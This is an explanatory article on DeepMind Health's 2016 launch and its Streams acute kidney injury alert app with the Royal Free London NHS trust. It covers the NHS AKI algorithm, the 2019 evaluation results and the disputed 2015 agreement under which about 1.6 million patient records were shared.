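# DeepMind Health and the Royal Free: the 2016 launch, the Streams app and the patient data agreement

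## What was DeepMind Health, and how did it come to work with the Royal Free?

DeepMind Health was the healthcare division of DeepMind, a London artificial intelligence company that Google bought in 2014. DeepMind launched the division on 24 February 2016 and presented two phone apps with it. Hark, which DeepMind had just acquired, replaced pagers and paper lists for assigning tasks on hospital wards. Streams alerted clinicians to acute kidney injury (AKI), a sudden fall in kidney function that can kill. DeepMind was developing Streams with the Royal Free London NHS Foundation Trust, usually called the Royal Free. Foundation trusts are public bodies that run many of the hospitals in the National Health Service (NHS), Britain's publicly funded health system, and this one ran the Royal Free, Barnet and Chase Farm hospitals. To build Streams, DeepMind received the identifiable records of about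 1.6 million of the trust's patients, which led to a dispute that involved journalists, regulators and the courts.

Mustafa Suleyman, a DeepMind co-founder and its head of applied AI, ran the new division. He began with about 15 people in a company of about 150, according to Business Insider's *Google's London AI powerhouse has set up a new healthcare division* (2016). DeepMind was then known for software that taught itself to beat people at arcade games, and its AlphaGo program was about to play a champion at the board game Go. The company had no experience of providing healthcare. Suleyman later explained the move in the first report of the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2017), a group of outside reviewers that the company set up. He said DeepMind had looked at fields including food distribution, transport, drones and drug discovery, and decided it could contribute most in health,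 especially in managing hospital data. He chose AKI as the first problem because it is serious, hard to prevent and "very generalizable to other conditions".

Neither app used AI. The Next Web's *Google's first DeepMind AI health project is missing something* (2016) quotes the company's statement that "to date, no machine learning has been involved in these projects." Machine learning is the branch of AI in which software finds patterns in data instead of following rules that people wrote. In the same statement, the company said machine learning had "obvious potential" and left any decision to use it to clinicians.

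### The doctors behind the two apps

Chris Laing, a consultant nephrologist (kidney specialist) and the Royal Free's associate medical director for patient safety, provided the kidney expertise. He helped design Streams and oversaw its first two pilots. Digital Health's *Google's AI outfit focuses on health tech* reported him as saying that he had seen blood results within seconds, intervened earlier and improved the care of more than half the patients the app identified. He was describing early pilots of an app he had co-designed, well before anyone had published an evaluation.

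Two surgeons at Imperial College London, Ara Darzi and Dominic King, developed the Hark app. Darzi, a member of the House of Lords, directed Imperial's Institute of Global Health Innovation; King was a clinical lecturer who studied patient safety. They spent five years on the app with staff at St Mary's Hospital, using money from the National Institute for Health Research, a public funder. They complained that hospital doctors carried a paper list of jobs, received more by pager every few minutes, and had no sound way of deciding what to do first. Imperial College London's *Researchers and Google DeepMind collaborate on app to support busy medics* reported early pilot data in which staff responded 37 per cent faster with Hark than with pagers. The more modest published test, which used simulated data, as DeepMind (2016) acknowledged that December, found that Hark improved the transfer of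 information between staff, who also thought it less distracting than a pager.

DeepMind bought Hark for an undisclosed sum and planned to add Hark's task management to Streams. King left his full-time post at Imperial in 2016 and became DeepMind's clinical lead. Darzi told reporters at the launch that DeepMind was "the world's most exciting technology company", but his praise carries less weight because DeepMind had just bought his own spinout. He later joined DeepMind's Health Advisory Board.

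### From July 2015 to the five-year deal

The work with the Royal Free had begun seven months earlier, in July 2015, when clinicians from the trust approached DeepMind about AKI. Professor Hugh Montgomery explained why in a BBC Radio 4 interview in May 2016, which medConfidential (2016), a medical privacy campaign group, transcribed in part. The NHS had told hospitals in 2014 to install a standard algorithm that spots possible AKI in blood results, but a doctor still had to look for the result, recognise what it meant and work out what to do. So "a bunch of clinicians went to DeepMind", Montgomery said, to ask for a platform that would send the alert straight to the right person.

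King told MPs the same story in the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2018). The partnership's most thorough critics, Julia Powles, a researcher in law and computing at Cambridge, and Hal Hodson, the journalist who had broken the data story in *New Scientist*, do not dispute it. But in *Google DeepMind and healthcare in an age of algorithms* (2017), they found no explanation for choosing an AI company to build an app that mainly displays data from other systems. King's evidence suggests a partial answer, that Streams was groundwork for AI as well as a kidney app. He said hospitals that still ran on pagers, paper prescriptions and fax machines had to become digital before anyone could apply AI widely in them.

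The main dates that followed, most of them from Powles and Hodson's reconstruction, were these:

- **29 September 2015.** The Royal Free and Google UK Limited signed an information sharing agreement. The National Data Guardian's *Ref 809* (2017), a letter from the office that advises on confidentiality in English health care, gives 30 September.
- **18 November 2015.** Patient records began to flow to servers that held them for DeepMind.
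- **December 2015.** Live tests of Streams began at the Royal Free.
- **28 January 2016.** DeepMind and the Royal Free signed a memorandum of understanding about future projects.
- **24 February 2016.** DeepMind Health launched in public.
- **29 April 2016.** *New Scientist* published the 2015 agreement and revealed how many records it covered.
- **10 November 2016.** DeepMind and the Royal Free signed new contracts to replace that agreement.

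DeepMind and the Royal Free announced the new contracts on 22 November as a five-year partnership. In *Working with the NHS to build lifesaving technology*, Suleyman (2016) promised to extend Streams to sepsis and other causes of organ failure, and to add the messaging and task management that Royal Free clinicians had asked for.

### Three principles and nine reviewers

In its launch post, DeepMind (2016) set out three principles for the division. The first was to value the expertise of clinicians and patients, who would "lead us every step of the way". The second was to support the NHS and the idea of care that is free at the point of use. The third was to build technology that worked with other systems "while absolutely protecting the confidentiality of patient data". The trade paper Digital Health, reporting at the time, gave the first principle as "nurses and doctors know best", which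 left out patients. Either the paper shortened the wording or DeepMind later changed it. The company also promised to keep the data in the UK and never to link them with Google accounts, but it did not mention how many people's records it already held.

Alongside the principles, DeepMind announced a panel of independent reviewers to examine its work with the NHS. The nine reviewers included Julian Huppert, a former MP whom the others elected as chair; the venture capitalist Eileen Burbidge; Richard Horton, the editor of *The Lancet*; and the kidney specialist Donal O'Donoghue. The Next Web described their role on 25 February, two months before public criticism began, but some later accounts treat the panel as a response to that criticism. One of these, Science Media Centre's *Launch of report from DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel*, dates the panel to June 2016, when the reviewers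 first met.

The reviewers could inspect data sharing agreements, security measures and product plans, and they planned to meet four times a year. They signed no non-disclosure agreements and could speak to the press whenever they liked. DeepMind gave them £50,000 a year for a secretariat and for outside experts, whom they could hire without its approval. In the first year they spent £59,315, including on lawyers and security testers. They were required only to publish an annual report. It was unusual for a private company to give reviewers such powers to inspect and publish, and Hetan Shah, who ran the Royal Statistical Society, urged other firms that handle sensitive data to do the same.

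DeepMind Health's independent reviewers at first served without pay to show their independence. By July 2017 the panel had concluded that this was "not sustainable", because members without a generous employer could not spare the time. The reviewers agreed to an honorarium of £6,157 a year, the standard rate for a non-executive director in the NHS, which each could keep or give away (DeepMind Health's *Independent Reviewers*, 2017).

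The harder objection was that Suleyman had personally appointed all nine reviewers. Powles and Hodson argued that people hand-picked by DeepMind were unlikely to be fundamentally at odds with it, and that such a panel might crowd out truly independent sceptics. They also pointed out that by the end of January 2017 the reviewers had published no minutes and voiced no concerns. Suleyman replied, in the panel's report, that he had known none of the members beforehand and had looked for people who would "yell at us". The reviewers said only that none of them had worked with him and that "many" had never met him, and they called the method of selection ad hoc. Quartz reported that Jon Baines, who chaired the National Association of Data Protection Officers, had noticed that nobody on the panel specialised in data protection.

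The first annual report partly contradicted the critics' prediction. The reviewers criticised the 2015 agreement as unclear and DeepMind for doing little to engage the public. But they had no remit to review the Royal Free's conduct. In November 2018 DeepMind announced that its health unit would move to Google, and Research Professional News reported that the review panel would close.

### The memorandum of understanding

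Four weeks before the launch, the Royal Free and DeepMind had set out a much larger plan in a memorandum dated 28 January 2016. The nine-page document is not legally binding. It became public only in June, after *New Scientist* obtained it through a freedom of information request.

DeepMind and the Royal Free described a "broad ranging, mutually beneficial partnership" and agreed to meet every quarter to set priorities. Their list of possible projects began with work similar to Streams, the real-time prediction of which patients would deteriorate, die or return to hospital after discharge. It also included managing beds and demand, deploying junior doctors, private messaging, mapping safety risks, reading medical images, and reading cardiotocography traces, which record a baby's heartbeat and the mother's contractions during labour. Each project was to have its own agreement.

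Both sides expected better care and lower costs. The Royal Free also hoped for "reputational gain from a strategic alliance with an unrivalled partner", and to be at the forefront of a promising technology. DeepMind wanted somewhere to test products in real clinical conditions, and advice on what to build. It also wanted, within five years, "data for machine learning research under appropriate regulatory and ethical approvals", a phrase that Business Insider's *Google hopes to apply machine learning to NHS data within 5 years* quoted in full. Powles and Hodson thought DeepMind mainly wanted the data. They may be right, but they left out the words about regulatory and ethical approvals. The omission matters because the memorandum recorded a hope of getting research data and did not provide any.

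In February, DeepMind publicly announced a much narrower project, an app for one condition that did not use AI. The Royal Free's board minutes from the same day, which the trust published in April, recorded the board's agreement to a partnership for "transformational analytics and artificial intelligence healthcare products", building on the kidney app. There were earlier signs of this interest in AI. In November 2015 DeepMind had taken a first step towards ethical approval for a study that would use machine learning to improve the prediction of AKI, and Laing had co-written an article that year in favour of predictive, algorithm-based tools for the condition.

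None of this contradicts what the company said at the launch, since it had not yet used machine learning and had openly mentioned the possibility. Somebody who followed the coverage closely could have guessed that AI might come later, but could not have known that the hospital and the company had already agreed a list of projects, or that access to research data was one of DeepMind's stated aims. The division was hiring for more than one app. Digital Health's *Google Deepmind recruits government health tech managers* (2016) reported in October that the team had doubled during the year from 20 to 40, and that the recruits included Will Cavendish, a former director general at the Department of Health.

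Huppert explained the gap differently, telling journalists in July 2017 that DeepMind had meant to begin with AI but had to "step back" when it found NHS data in worse shape than it had hoped. This is plausible and fits King's remarks about pagers and fax machines, but it was guesswork, because Burbidge confirmed at the same briefing that the panel had never discussed with DeepMind how its plans for the Royal Free had changed.

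### Research projects and legal terms

DeepMind began machine learning research with the NHS in 2016, at hospitals other than the Royal Free. In July it announced a project with Moorfields Eye Hospital, which would supply one million anonymised eye scans so that software could learn to detect disease earlier. DeepMind (2016) credited the idea to Pearse Keane, a Moorfields ophthalmologist who had contacted the company. A project with University College London Hospitals followed in August, using about 700 anonymised scans to speed up radiotherapy planning for head and neck cancer. Meyer (2016), in *Google's DeepMind Partners with British Doctors on Oral Cancer*, explained that the aim was to shorten the slow work of mapping exactly which tissue to treat.

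Streams needed *identifiable data*, meaning records with a name, an NHS number or other details that point to a particular person, because doctors had to know whose kidneys were failing. Under the Data Protection Act 1998, the UK law then in force, a *data controller* decides why and how to use personal data and carries the main legal responsibility for them. A *data processor* handles the data on the controller's behalf and may act only on its instructions. Under the 2015 agreement, the Royal Free was the controller and DeepMind was the processor. NHS confidentiality rules also distinguish *direct care*, which means preventing, investigating or treating illness in an identified individual, from other uses of patient data. For direct care, staff may share the relevant parts of a patient's record on the basis of *implied consent*. They don't have to ask the patient outright, because someone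 who accepts treatment can expect the people providing it to see what they need, as when a surgeon hands a patient over to a nurse after an operation. For other purposes, an organisation generally needs the patient's explicit consent or some other legal authority to obtain identifiable records.

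## How did Streams work, and did it improve care?

DeepMind and the Royal Free built Streams because acute kidney injury (AKI) is common in hospitals and doctors often notice it late. *Service evaluation of the implementation of a digitally-enabled care pathway* (Connell, Montgomery and colleagues, 2017), the published plan for evaluating the app, estimated that AKI affects up to 15% of people admitted to UK hospitals and up to 20% of those admitted as emergencies. Common causes are infection, dehydration, drugs that harm the kidneys and blockages of the urinary tract. AKI often causes no symptoms, so the first sign may be a blood result that nobody has looked at yet. NHS England (2014) warned hospitals in a safety alert that patients were dying or being severely harmed because AKI was detected late.

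### Deaths with AKI and preventable deaths

The usual figure in the case for Streams was 40,000 deaths a year. Think Kidneys, the NHS's national AKI programme, said in its announcement *Google DeepMind Collaboration with the NHS for Safer Care* (2016) that AKI contributes to up to 40,000 UK deaths a year. The number seems to come from research by Michael Bedford and the health economist Marion Kerr. Bedford described it as an estimate of excess hospital deaths with AKI in England alone, meaning deaths beyond the number expected without the condition. He thought the true number might be higher, so "up to 40,000 in the UK" is a loose version of his estimate. AKI did not necessarily cause all of these deaths, since it is often a sign that a severe illness such as sepsis is already overwhelming the body.

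A larger figure, of up to 100,000 hospital deaths a year, comes from a 2009 national enquiry. It covers deaths *associated* with AKI, whatever the patient died of, and the UK Renal Registry (2020) was still using it. *Acute kidney injury identification* (Savino, 2021) reports that the enquiry also concluded that better recognition of AKI could prevent a quarter to a third of those deaths.

In November 2016 Suleyman wrote that at least 10,000 people a year die in UK hospitals "through entirely preventable causes", and that about 40% of patients could avoid intensive care if the right clinician acted sooner. The 10,000 figure covers preventable deaths of every kind, but readers could easily take it as the toll of AKI because his post was about an AKI app. It is also much lower than the 25,000 to 33,000 preventable deaths from AKI alone that the 2009 enquiry implies. None of these figures is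 an estimate of how many people a phone alert could save.

### The NHS AKI algorithm

Streams used the standard NHS algorithm, which hospitals had to install in their laboratory software by 9 March 2015. Biochemists, kidney doctors and software suppliers had developed it in 2013 from an international definition of AKI. Until then, some hospitals had written their own rules and many had none. NHS England pointed out that one hospital's system could miss a patient whom another's would detect.

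The rule is simple arithmetic. Whenever the laboratory measures a patient's creatinine, the software looks up earlier results and makes up to three comparisons, which Sawhney, Fluck and colleagues (2015), in *Acute kidney injury*, set out as follows:

- **Past 7 days.** The software divides the new result by the lowest one from the past week. A ratio of 1.5 or more means possible AKI.
- **8 to 365 days ago.** It divides the new result by the median, or middle value, of the results from this period. The threshold is again 1.5.
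- **Past 48 hours.** It subtracts the lowest result in this period from the new one. A rise of more than 26 micromoles per litre means possible AKI, even if the ratio is below 1.5.

If there are two baselines, the software uses the one that gives the higher ratio, according to the UK Renal Registry's instructions to laboratories. Stage 1 is a ratio from 1.5 up to 2, or a rise in creatinine of more than 26 within 48 hours. Stage 2 is a ratio from 2 up to 3. Stage 3, the most severe, is a ratio of 3 or more, or a ratio of at least 1.5 with creatinine above 354.

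Suppose a man's blood tests over the past year show a median creatinine of 80 micromoles per litre. When he comes into hospital, his creatinine is 130, which is 1.63 times his median and counts as stage 1. The next day it is 250, or 3.13 times his median, so the software reports stage 3. If the software had compared 250 only with the previous day's result, which was already raised, the ratio would have been 1.92, still stage 1.

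Hill and Selby (2014), in *Acute Kidney Injury Warning Algorithm Best Practice Guidance*, warned laboratories that any rule of this kind would produce both false alarms and misses. For instance, fluid from a drip can dilute a blood sample, and the falsely low result then becomes the baseline. Some laboratory systems also store a failed test as zero. Dialysis patients and people with stable chronic kidney disease set off false alarms too. A patient whose creatinine is normally about 200 can drift to 230 without any new injury, and that rise is enough for a stage 1 result. The UK Renal Registry's January 2024 revision of the guidance has the same thresholds and list of errors.

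The algorithm can also miss patients. If a patient has had no blood test in the past year, it has no baseline and can only mark a high result as unexplained and suggest an early repeat. Sawhney and colleagues tried the rule on 2003 records from the Grampian region of Scotland. It detected 300 (91.2%) of the 329 patients whose hospital discharge codes recorded AKI. A broader version detected 96.7%, but it would have flagged 7,106 patients instead of 4,373. These percentages probably apply mainly to clear cases, because hospitals recorded AKI in the discharge codes of only some of the patients who had it.

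### From the laboratory to the bedside

NHS England let each hospital decide how to get the algorithm's results to clinicians. At the Royal Free Hospital, doctors usually checked blood results in a batch on a desktop computer at the end of the day. Laboratory staff phoned the ward about results that suggested AKI. If the ward doctors wanted a kidney specialist, they paged one and waited for a reply.

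With Streams, the laboratory's computer sent each creatinine result straight to the app's servers. The servers ran the NHS algorithm, using earlier tests from the hospital, its outpatient clinics and GPs. If the algorithm found possible AKI, the system alerted the specialists on their iPhones within moments. The app showed the AKI stage, a graph of the patient's creatinine, previous diagnoses, earlier episodes of AKI, and warnings of dangerous complications such as high potassium.

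Connell, Montgomery and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluation of a digitally-enabled care pathway for acute kidney injury management*, described how staff responded to alerts. A kidney registrar (a doctor training in the specialty) was on site day and night and received every alert, as did a consultant. Specialist nurses who look after deteriorating patients received alerts for stages 2 and 3. The app filtered out children, and the team did not follow up patients who were on dialysis or already in intensive care. Team members used the app to decide whom to see first and to record what they had done. They aimed to review every case within two hours, and life-threatening ones immediately. At the bedside they followed a standard care protocol and left a copy in the patient's paper notes. The ward team usually remained in charge. Streams sent another alert if the AKI got worse or had not resolved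 after 48 hours.

The app added a way to alert specialists who had not asked about the patient, and it gave them enough information to judge how urgent the case was. None of this required machine learning. NHS England wanted every hospital to make the same calculation, and software that learned its own criteria would have defeated that purpose. The Royal Free Hospital (2016) told the National Data Guardian in a July letter that it was not using the historical records in Streams for machine learning or to develop algorithms. Work on the separate AKI study had not started.

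### Prototype tests and launch on the wards

The Royal Free tested prototypes of Streams on 14–16 December 2015, 6–12 February 2016 and 9–11 May 2016, for a total of thirteen days. Staff checked the wireless connection, how easy the app was to use, and whether its data matched those in the hospital's other systems. The hospital told the National Data Guardian that clinicians had not relied on Streams for patient care and would not until safety checks were complete.

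This is hard to reconcile with Laing's claim at the launch, after only ten days of testing, that Streams had already improved patients' care. Perhaps he confirmed each result in the usual systems before acting, in which case both accounts could be true. But the claim rests on one doctor's impression. The hospital's description of the tests as technical checks became important when regulators asked whether the tests counted as direct care.

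The UK medicines and devices regulator registered Streams as a Class I medical device, the lowest-risk class, on 30 August 2016. The hospital began using the app in January 2017 and spent 16 weeks adjusting it and the team's procedures. Then 47 clinicians used the finished version on six shared iPhones during an 18-week evaluation, from 8 May to 10 September.

### How the evaluation worked

Researchers at University College London and St George's, University of London, published their analysis of the results in July 2019. They compared the evaluation period with May 2016 to January 2017, before the new system was fully in place, and compared the Royal Free Hospital with the trust's Barnet Hospital, which did not have Streams. If outcomes improved equally at both hospitals, something other than the app was probably responsible.

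One paper covered patients who already had AKI when they arrived as emergencies. The other, *Implementation of a Digitally Enabled Care Pathway (Part 1)* (Connell, Raine and colleagues, 2019), covered those who developed it in hospital. During the Streams period, the Royal Free Hospital had 439 confirmed episodes in the first group and 480 in the second. The primary outcome, the main result that the researchers had chosen in advance, was kidney recovery, which they defined as creatinine returning to no more than 120% of the patient's baseline before discharge.

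The table shows *odds ratios* with 95% confidence intervals. In the middle column, 1 means no change at the Royal Free Hospital, and a higher number means the outcome became more likely. In the last column, 1 means the change was the same as at Barnet.

| Outcome | Change at the Royal Free Hospital | Change relative to Barnet |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney recovery, emergency patients | 1.03 (0.56–1.87) | 1.10 (0.48–2.53) |
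| Kidney recovery, other inpatients | 1.00 (0.58–1.71) | 1.24 (0.53–2.92) |
| Death within 30 days, emergency patients | 0.44 (0.19–1.01) | 0.52 (0.16–1.67) |
| Death within 30 days, other inpatients | 1.18 (0.55–2.52) | 1.07 (0.36–3.15) |
| Cardiac arrests, whole hospital | 0.55 (0.38–0.76) | 1.13 (0.63–1.99) |

Connell and colleagues found no immediate improvement in kidney recovery in either group. Recovery among emergency patients improved gradually over the 18 weeks, but not significantly more than at Barnet. The trend was no longer significant after the researchers adjusted for differences between patients.

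The intervals are very wide, however, so the results are compatible with either substantial benefit or substantial harm. The 2017 plan had expected about 100 patients a week, enough to detect a 10 to 15% increase in the odds of recovery if the study ran for long enough. There were only about 51 confirmed episodes a week, and the researchers split these between two papers.

Other factors may also explain the lack of effect. Creatinine can take hours or days to rise after the kidneys are injured, so even an instant alert may come too late. Also, before Streams, about 15% of the Royal Free Hospital's AKI patients died within 30 days, compared with 18.1% nationally. A hospital with worse results might have gained more.

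### Faster recognition and treatment

The clearest improvement was that staff missed fewer cases of AKI. Junior doctors from outside the project read the notes of 508 emergency patients from January to September in both 2016 and 2017. The share of cases that nobody had recognised fell from 12.4% (33 patients) to 3.3% (8 patients). Staff also recognised AKI sooner, although the laboratory was not releasing results any faster.

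Some of this may be due to better record-keeping. The researchers counted AKI as recognised when someone wrote it in the notes, and the new procedure required the team to put a completed protocol there. They also had no figures from Barnet for this part of the study. Still, better record-keeping is unlikely to explain all of a fall this large, and one kind of treatment became faster too. The median time before doctors stopped or adjusted drugs that might harm the kidneys fell from 207.5 to 145 minutes, though this involved only 71 patients and was barely significant (p = 0.047). The time to treatment also fell from 114 to 100 minutes for infection or dehydration and from 268 to 224 minutes for a blocked urinary tract, but either change could easily have been due to chance.

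A specialist looked at the typical alert within 11.5 minutes for emergency patients and 14 minutes for other inpatients. So the team used the app promptly, but these times can't be compared with earlier ones because nobody received such alerts before Streams.

### Cardiac arrests and costs

Cardiac arrests fell sharply at the Royal Free Hospital, but they also fell at Barnet. Barnet was running its own programmes on sepsis and deteriorating patients, so the two hospitals may have improved for different reasons. The counts covered the whole hospital, not only people with AKI, and left out patients with an order not to attempt resuscitation. Staff reported that Streams prompted earlier conversations about the end of life. If these led to more such orders, the number of recorded arrests would fall even if nobody's health had improved.

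The cost of treating an inpatient with AKI fell by £2,123 per admission relative to Barnet, with a confidence interval from £222 to £4,024. With a longer baseline period, the estimate was £1,631. The 2017 plan was to compare any savings with the cost of the alerting system, but the researchers could not obtain that cost. They calculated that the system would save money if the technology cost less than about £1,600 per admission. The source of the savings is unclear. Connell and colleagues named length of stay as one of the main contributors, but their analysis found that inpatients stayed longer at both hospitals after Streams arrived. No single component of cost changed significantly.

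### What staff thought

For *Implementation of a Digitally Enabled Care Pathway (Part 2)* (2019), Connell, Black and colleagues interviewed 19 clinicians, 16 of them from the response team. Many liked having results on a phone. One kidney doctor guessed it saved "at least a couple of hours in a day", and a nurse believed it had saved lives. Alerts seemed especially useful for surgical patients, whose doctors tend to have other priorities.

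Other staff, particularly junior ones, found it gave them more work. One nurse mentioned eight or nine referrals on some days. Kidney doctors complained of "nonsense alerts" from the NHS algorithm, and one routinely dismissed stage 1 cases. Some worried about patients who now appeared on their phones but were still under another team's care, and felt awkward giving advice nobody had asked for. Team members could see each other's decisions in the app, and some were surprised at how often they disagreed. The interviews began during the adjustment period, so they may include complaints about problems the team later fixed.

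### How much was due to the app?

The evaluation could not separate the effect of Streams from the effects of the new response team and care protocol, because the hospital introduced all three together. The hospital formed the team from existing kidney doctors and nurses, without hiring more, but they now went to patients whom no one had referred to them. Perhaps a simpler alert to the same team would have worked just as well.

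DeepMind employees, including Suleyman and King, helped write the 2019 papers, as did Laing. Laing and the lead author, Alistair Connell, decided which alerts were for genuine AKI. An independent committee that included a patient reviewed the analyses, and the researchers reported plainly that the main outcome had not improved. The involvement of Laing and DeepMind staff is more reason to be cautious about the favourable results than to doubt the unfavourable one.

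The early promises went well beyond this evidence. In November 2016 Suleyman predicted that the finished system would free more than half a million staff hours a year at the Royal Free alone. DeepMind (2017) reported the following February that some nurses thought they were saving up to two hours a day. Even if all 47 users had saved two hours every day, the total would have been about 34,000 hours a year. Suleyman was describing a much larger product than the AKI app, but the published evaluations did not measure hours saved, nor did they show that Streams saved lives. The fall in deaths among emergency patients was large enough to justify a bigger study, but it was not statistically significant, and there was no similar fall among other inpatients.

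Research on other AKI alerts had given mixed results by 2019. In a randomised trial published in 2015, text-message alerts improved neither treatment nor outcomes, which was one reason the Royal Free paired its alerts with a specialist team. A large study later found small but lasting falls in deaths, dialysis and length of stay after several hospitals introduced an alert. At one English hospital, deaths among AKI patients fell after staff combined alerts with training and an outreach team. But the number of recorded cases also rose steeply, which could have lowered the death rate without any change in care if the added cases were milder.

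Later national figures do not show conclusively whether alerts help. The UK Kidney Association (2025) reported that recorded AKI was still increasing and that 43% of people who developed stage 3 AKI in hospital died within 30 days. Hospitals still differ in how they detect the condition and alert staff, more than a decade after NHS England told them all to use one algorithm. *Tackling unwarranted variation in the detection and alerting of acute kidney injury*, from the NHS improvement programme GIRFT, gives them new guidance on standardising both.

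## What patient data did the agreement cover, and on what terms?

The eight-page 2015 agreement let DeepMind use the records of every patient the Royal Free had admitted since 2010 to work on many conditions, although Streams dealt with only one.

### Parties, purposes and limits

DeepMind did the work but was not a party to the agreement. Subir Mondal, the Royal Free's head of information governance, signed for the trust, and Suleyman signed for Google UK Limited. Google UK Limited also held the contract for the servers. The trust attributed this to "group contractual reasons" in *Request for information* (2016), its letter of 1 July to the National Data Guardian. Similar reasons may explain why Google, rather than DeepMind, was a party to the data agreement.

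Powles and Hodson dated the agreement to 29 September 2015, but the Information Commissioner (ICO) dated it to 30 September, according to Inside Privacy's *UK Hospital DeepMind Trial Failed to Comply with UK Data Protection Law*. The parties may have signed it on the 29th and had it take effect the next day, since its two-year term ended on 29 September 2017.

The agreement allowed DeepMind to use the data for "Patient Safety Alerts for AKI" and to build tools for real-time analysis, detection, diagnosis and decision support "across a range of diagnoses and organ systems". DeepMind could also use the data to help create Patient Rescue, an experimental platform that would provide "analytics as a service for NHS Hospital Trusts". Staff would use it partly to follow national clinical guidelines, according to ITPro's *Google's DeepMind can read 1.6 million NHS patients' records*. Powles and Hodson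 concluded that DeepMind could have built a system for any illness or part of the body. A Google spokesperson told MedCity News (2016) that Patient Rescue was an old name for Streams. That may be true, since the app had at least one other early name, Waking. But the agreement's description fits a general platform better than a kidney app.

The agreement said DeepMind would receive five years of old records "to aid service evaluation and audit of the new product", according to the wording medConfidential copied out. The Royal Free also wanted doctors to see these records in the app, a sensible clinical reason that the agreement did not give. The Royal Free told the National Data Guardian that a doctor might need to know, for instance, that a patient had already had AKI four times in three years.

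A company under contract to Google was to store the data in the UK, outside DeepMind's offices, and DeepMind had to delete its copy when the agreement expired. No other part of Google's business could use the data, according to Silicon UK's *Agreement Gives Google DeepMind Access To Sensitive NHS Data*. But Powles and Hodson found that the agreement did not address how to separate the records from the personal data Google already held. Both accounts may be right, because banning other parts of a company from using data does not determine where the data is kept or who can access it. In The Independent, Suleyman repeated DeepMind's launch promise never to link the data with Google accounts. Powles and Hodson did not doubt his sincerity, but they found little or no legal basis for the promise in the agreement.

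They found nothing in it to restrict machine learning either. Yet in May 2016 a Royal Free spokesman told the technology site TechCrunch that DeepMind could not apply AI to the data under the agreement. He may have been thinking of the separate rules on medical research, which applied whatever the contract allowed. DeepMind said in its FAQs that summer that it would announce any such use on its website and seek research approval.

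The Royal Free said it had drafted the document jointly with DeepMind, using the Data Protection Act and the ICO's guidance. medConfidential thought someone had pasted it together from several other documents. It noticed that the text listed only six of the seven Caldicott principles, the NHS's rules for handling confidential patient information. The seventh dates from 2013, so the drafters had probably copied an older list. The National Data Guardian (2016), in *The Royal Free Hospital's sharing of data with Google DeepMind*, also found that the document mixed in terms from a contract between two data controllers, although the Royal Free described DeepMind as a processor, and that it therefore lacked some necessary controls. The parties also did not record what either would pay or give the other in return.

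### What was in the records

The data came partly as a bulk copy of old records and partly as a continuing supply of new ones. They included:

- **Identifiers.** These included names, NHS numbers and hospital numbers.
- **Blood tests.** DeepMind received the results of every blood test at the Royal Free in the previous five years, then a live feed of new results.
- **Hospital stays.** The records covered every admission, discharge and transfer at the trust's hospitals, going back to 2010.
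- **Emergency and critical care.** DeepMind received electronic records of patients entering and leaving both.
- **Diagnoses and procedures.** These were the standard codes that hospitals record for each completed inpatient stay.

The coded records came from the returns that hospitals prepare for the Secondary Uses Service, a national NHS database for planning and payments. The trust updated part of the data only once a month. The National Data Guardian pointed out that the published agreement did not cover the GP blood tests that Streams also used, and that the GPs, not the hospital, were the data controllers for those tests. She planned to ask whether the trust had made agreements with the GPs.

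Some of the codes, such as those for diabetes, kidney stones and transplants, had a clear connection with kidney disease, but others, such as those for setting broken bones, had none. *New Scientist*, quoted in Slashdot's *Google AI Has Access To 1.6M People's NHS Records*, reported that the data would include information about people with HIV, drug overdoses and abortions. The full set of records for every patient would include such details even if DeepMind did not ask for them, because HIV can appear among an inpatient's diagnoses whatever the reason for the stay, an overdose in an emergency record, and an abortion among the coded procedures.

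### What the 1.6 million figure counts

The commonly cited figure of 1.6 million has two meanings in the sources. *New Scientist* and a University of Cambridge press release on Powles and Hodson's research gave it as the number of patients who used the trust's hospitals each year. Powles and Hodson took the same annual figure from an NHS website, but said the exact number of people in the data was unknown and wrote of "millions". The ICO counted about 1.6 million partial records in the transfer itself, belonging to people who had come for treatment in the previous five years.

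The 1.6 million figure is unlikely to be both the number of patients the trust saw each year and the number whose records were transferred. If 1.6 million different people had come every year, five years of records would have covered many more. Perhaps the annual figure counts visits, so regular patients appear several times. The ICO's version is better supported because the ICO investigated the transfer. It also fits the trust's later estimate of about 2 million records, given in *Key Q&A for media*, a confidential Royal Free London briefing from November 2016. The trust added that many of these records were not full medical histories and often amounted to a single blood test.

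### Checks before and after the transfer

Patient data began to reach the servers on 18 November 2015, according to the Royal Free's answer to a freedom of information request. The later court case used different dates. Kamil (2023), in *Case Law, Prismall v Google UK Ltd*, described a single transfer of historical data in October 2015 and a live feed that began around the same time.

DeepMind and the Royal Free went through only one formal check before the transfer, the information governance toolkit, a form on which organisations assess whether their own systems are secure enough for NHS data. About 1,500 outside bodies had used it. DeepMind gave itself 100%, and Suleyman told *The Guardian* that "pretty much nobody else" had scored so high. The newspaper later removed from his quotation an incorrect statement that the NHS body behind the toolkit approves data sharing agreements.

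That body, later called NHS Digital, reviewed DeepMind's form in December 2015, after the data had been transferred. It was satisfied with the data centre's security and later confirmed this with a visit. Its role did not include assessing the agreement or whether DeepMind should have the records at all. The score was therefore some evidence that the data was well protected from theft by outsiders, but it was not relevant to the objections critics later raised.

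The trust also carried out a *privacy impact assessment*, in which an organisation identifies a project's risks to people's privacy and decides how to reduce them. It began on 8 October 2015, more than a week after the agreement. The copy DeepMind later published was labelled version 0.1 and dated 27 January 2016. Powles and Hodson found that it did not consider the historical records, or the patients who never had the blood test that Streams relied on. The National Data Guardian thought an assessment at the start would have helped the trust prevent many of the later problems.

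Powles and Hodson named three public bodies that the partners had not approached before the transfer:

- **The ICO** could have given informal advice on data protection.
- **The Health Research Authority** has a Confidentiality Advisory Group, which can recommend the use of identifiable records without patients' consent.
- **The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA)** could have told them whether to register Streams as a medical device before the first live tests in December.

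DeepMind responded that "we sought all the approvals we believed to be necessary". In March 2016 the partners asked the Health Research Authority about a study of the care patients received after an alert. It advised them that this was service evaluation, not research, but by then DeepMind had held the records for four months. The MHRA said it had been in contact with Google only since 4 May 2016, five days after the *New Scientist* article. The Royal Free and DeepMind argued that they had needed no approval for small "user tests", each with up to six clinicians. From July they stopped using Streams for several months until they had registered it.

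### What the public learned in February and April 2016

At the February launch, DeepMind did not say how many people's records it held or what they contained. medConfidential searched for public mentions of historical bulk data from that time and found none. Nobody had told the patients either, although there were precedents for doing so. When health organisations around Bristol set up a shared record system in 2015, for example, they wrote to everyone in the area and explained how to opt out.

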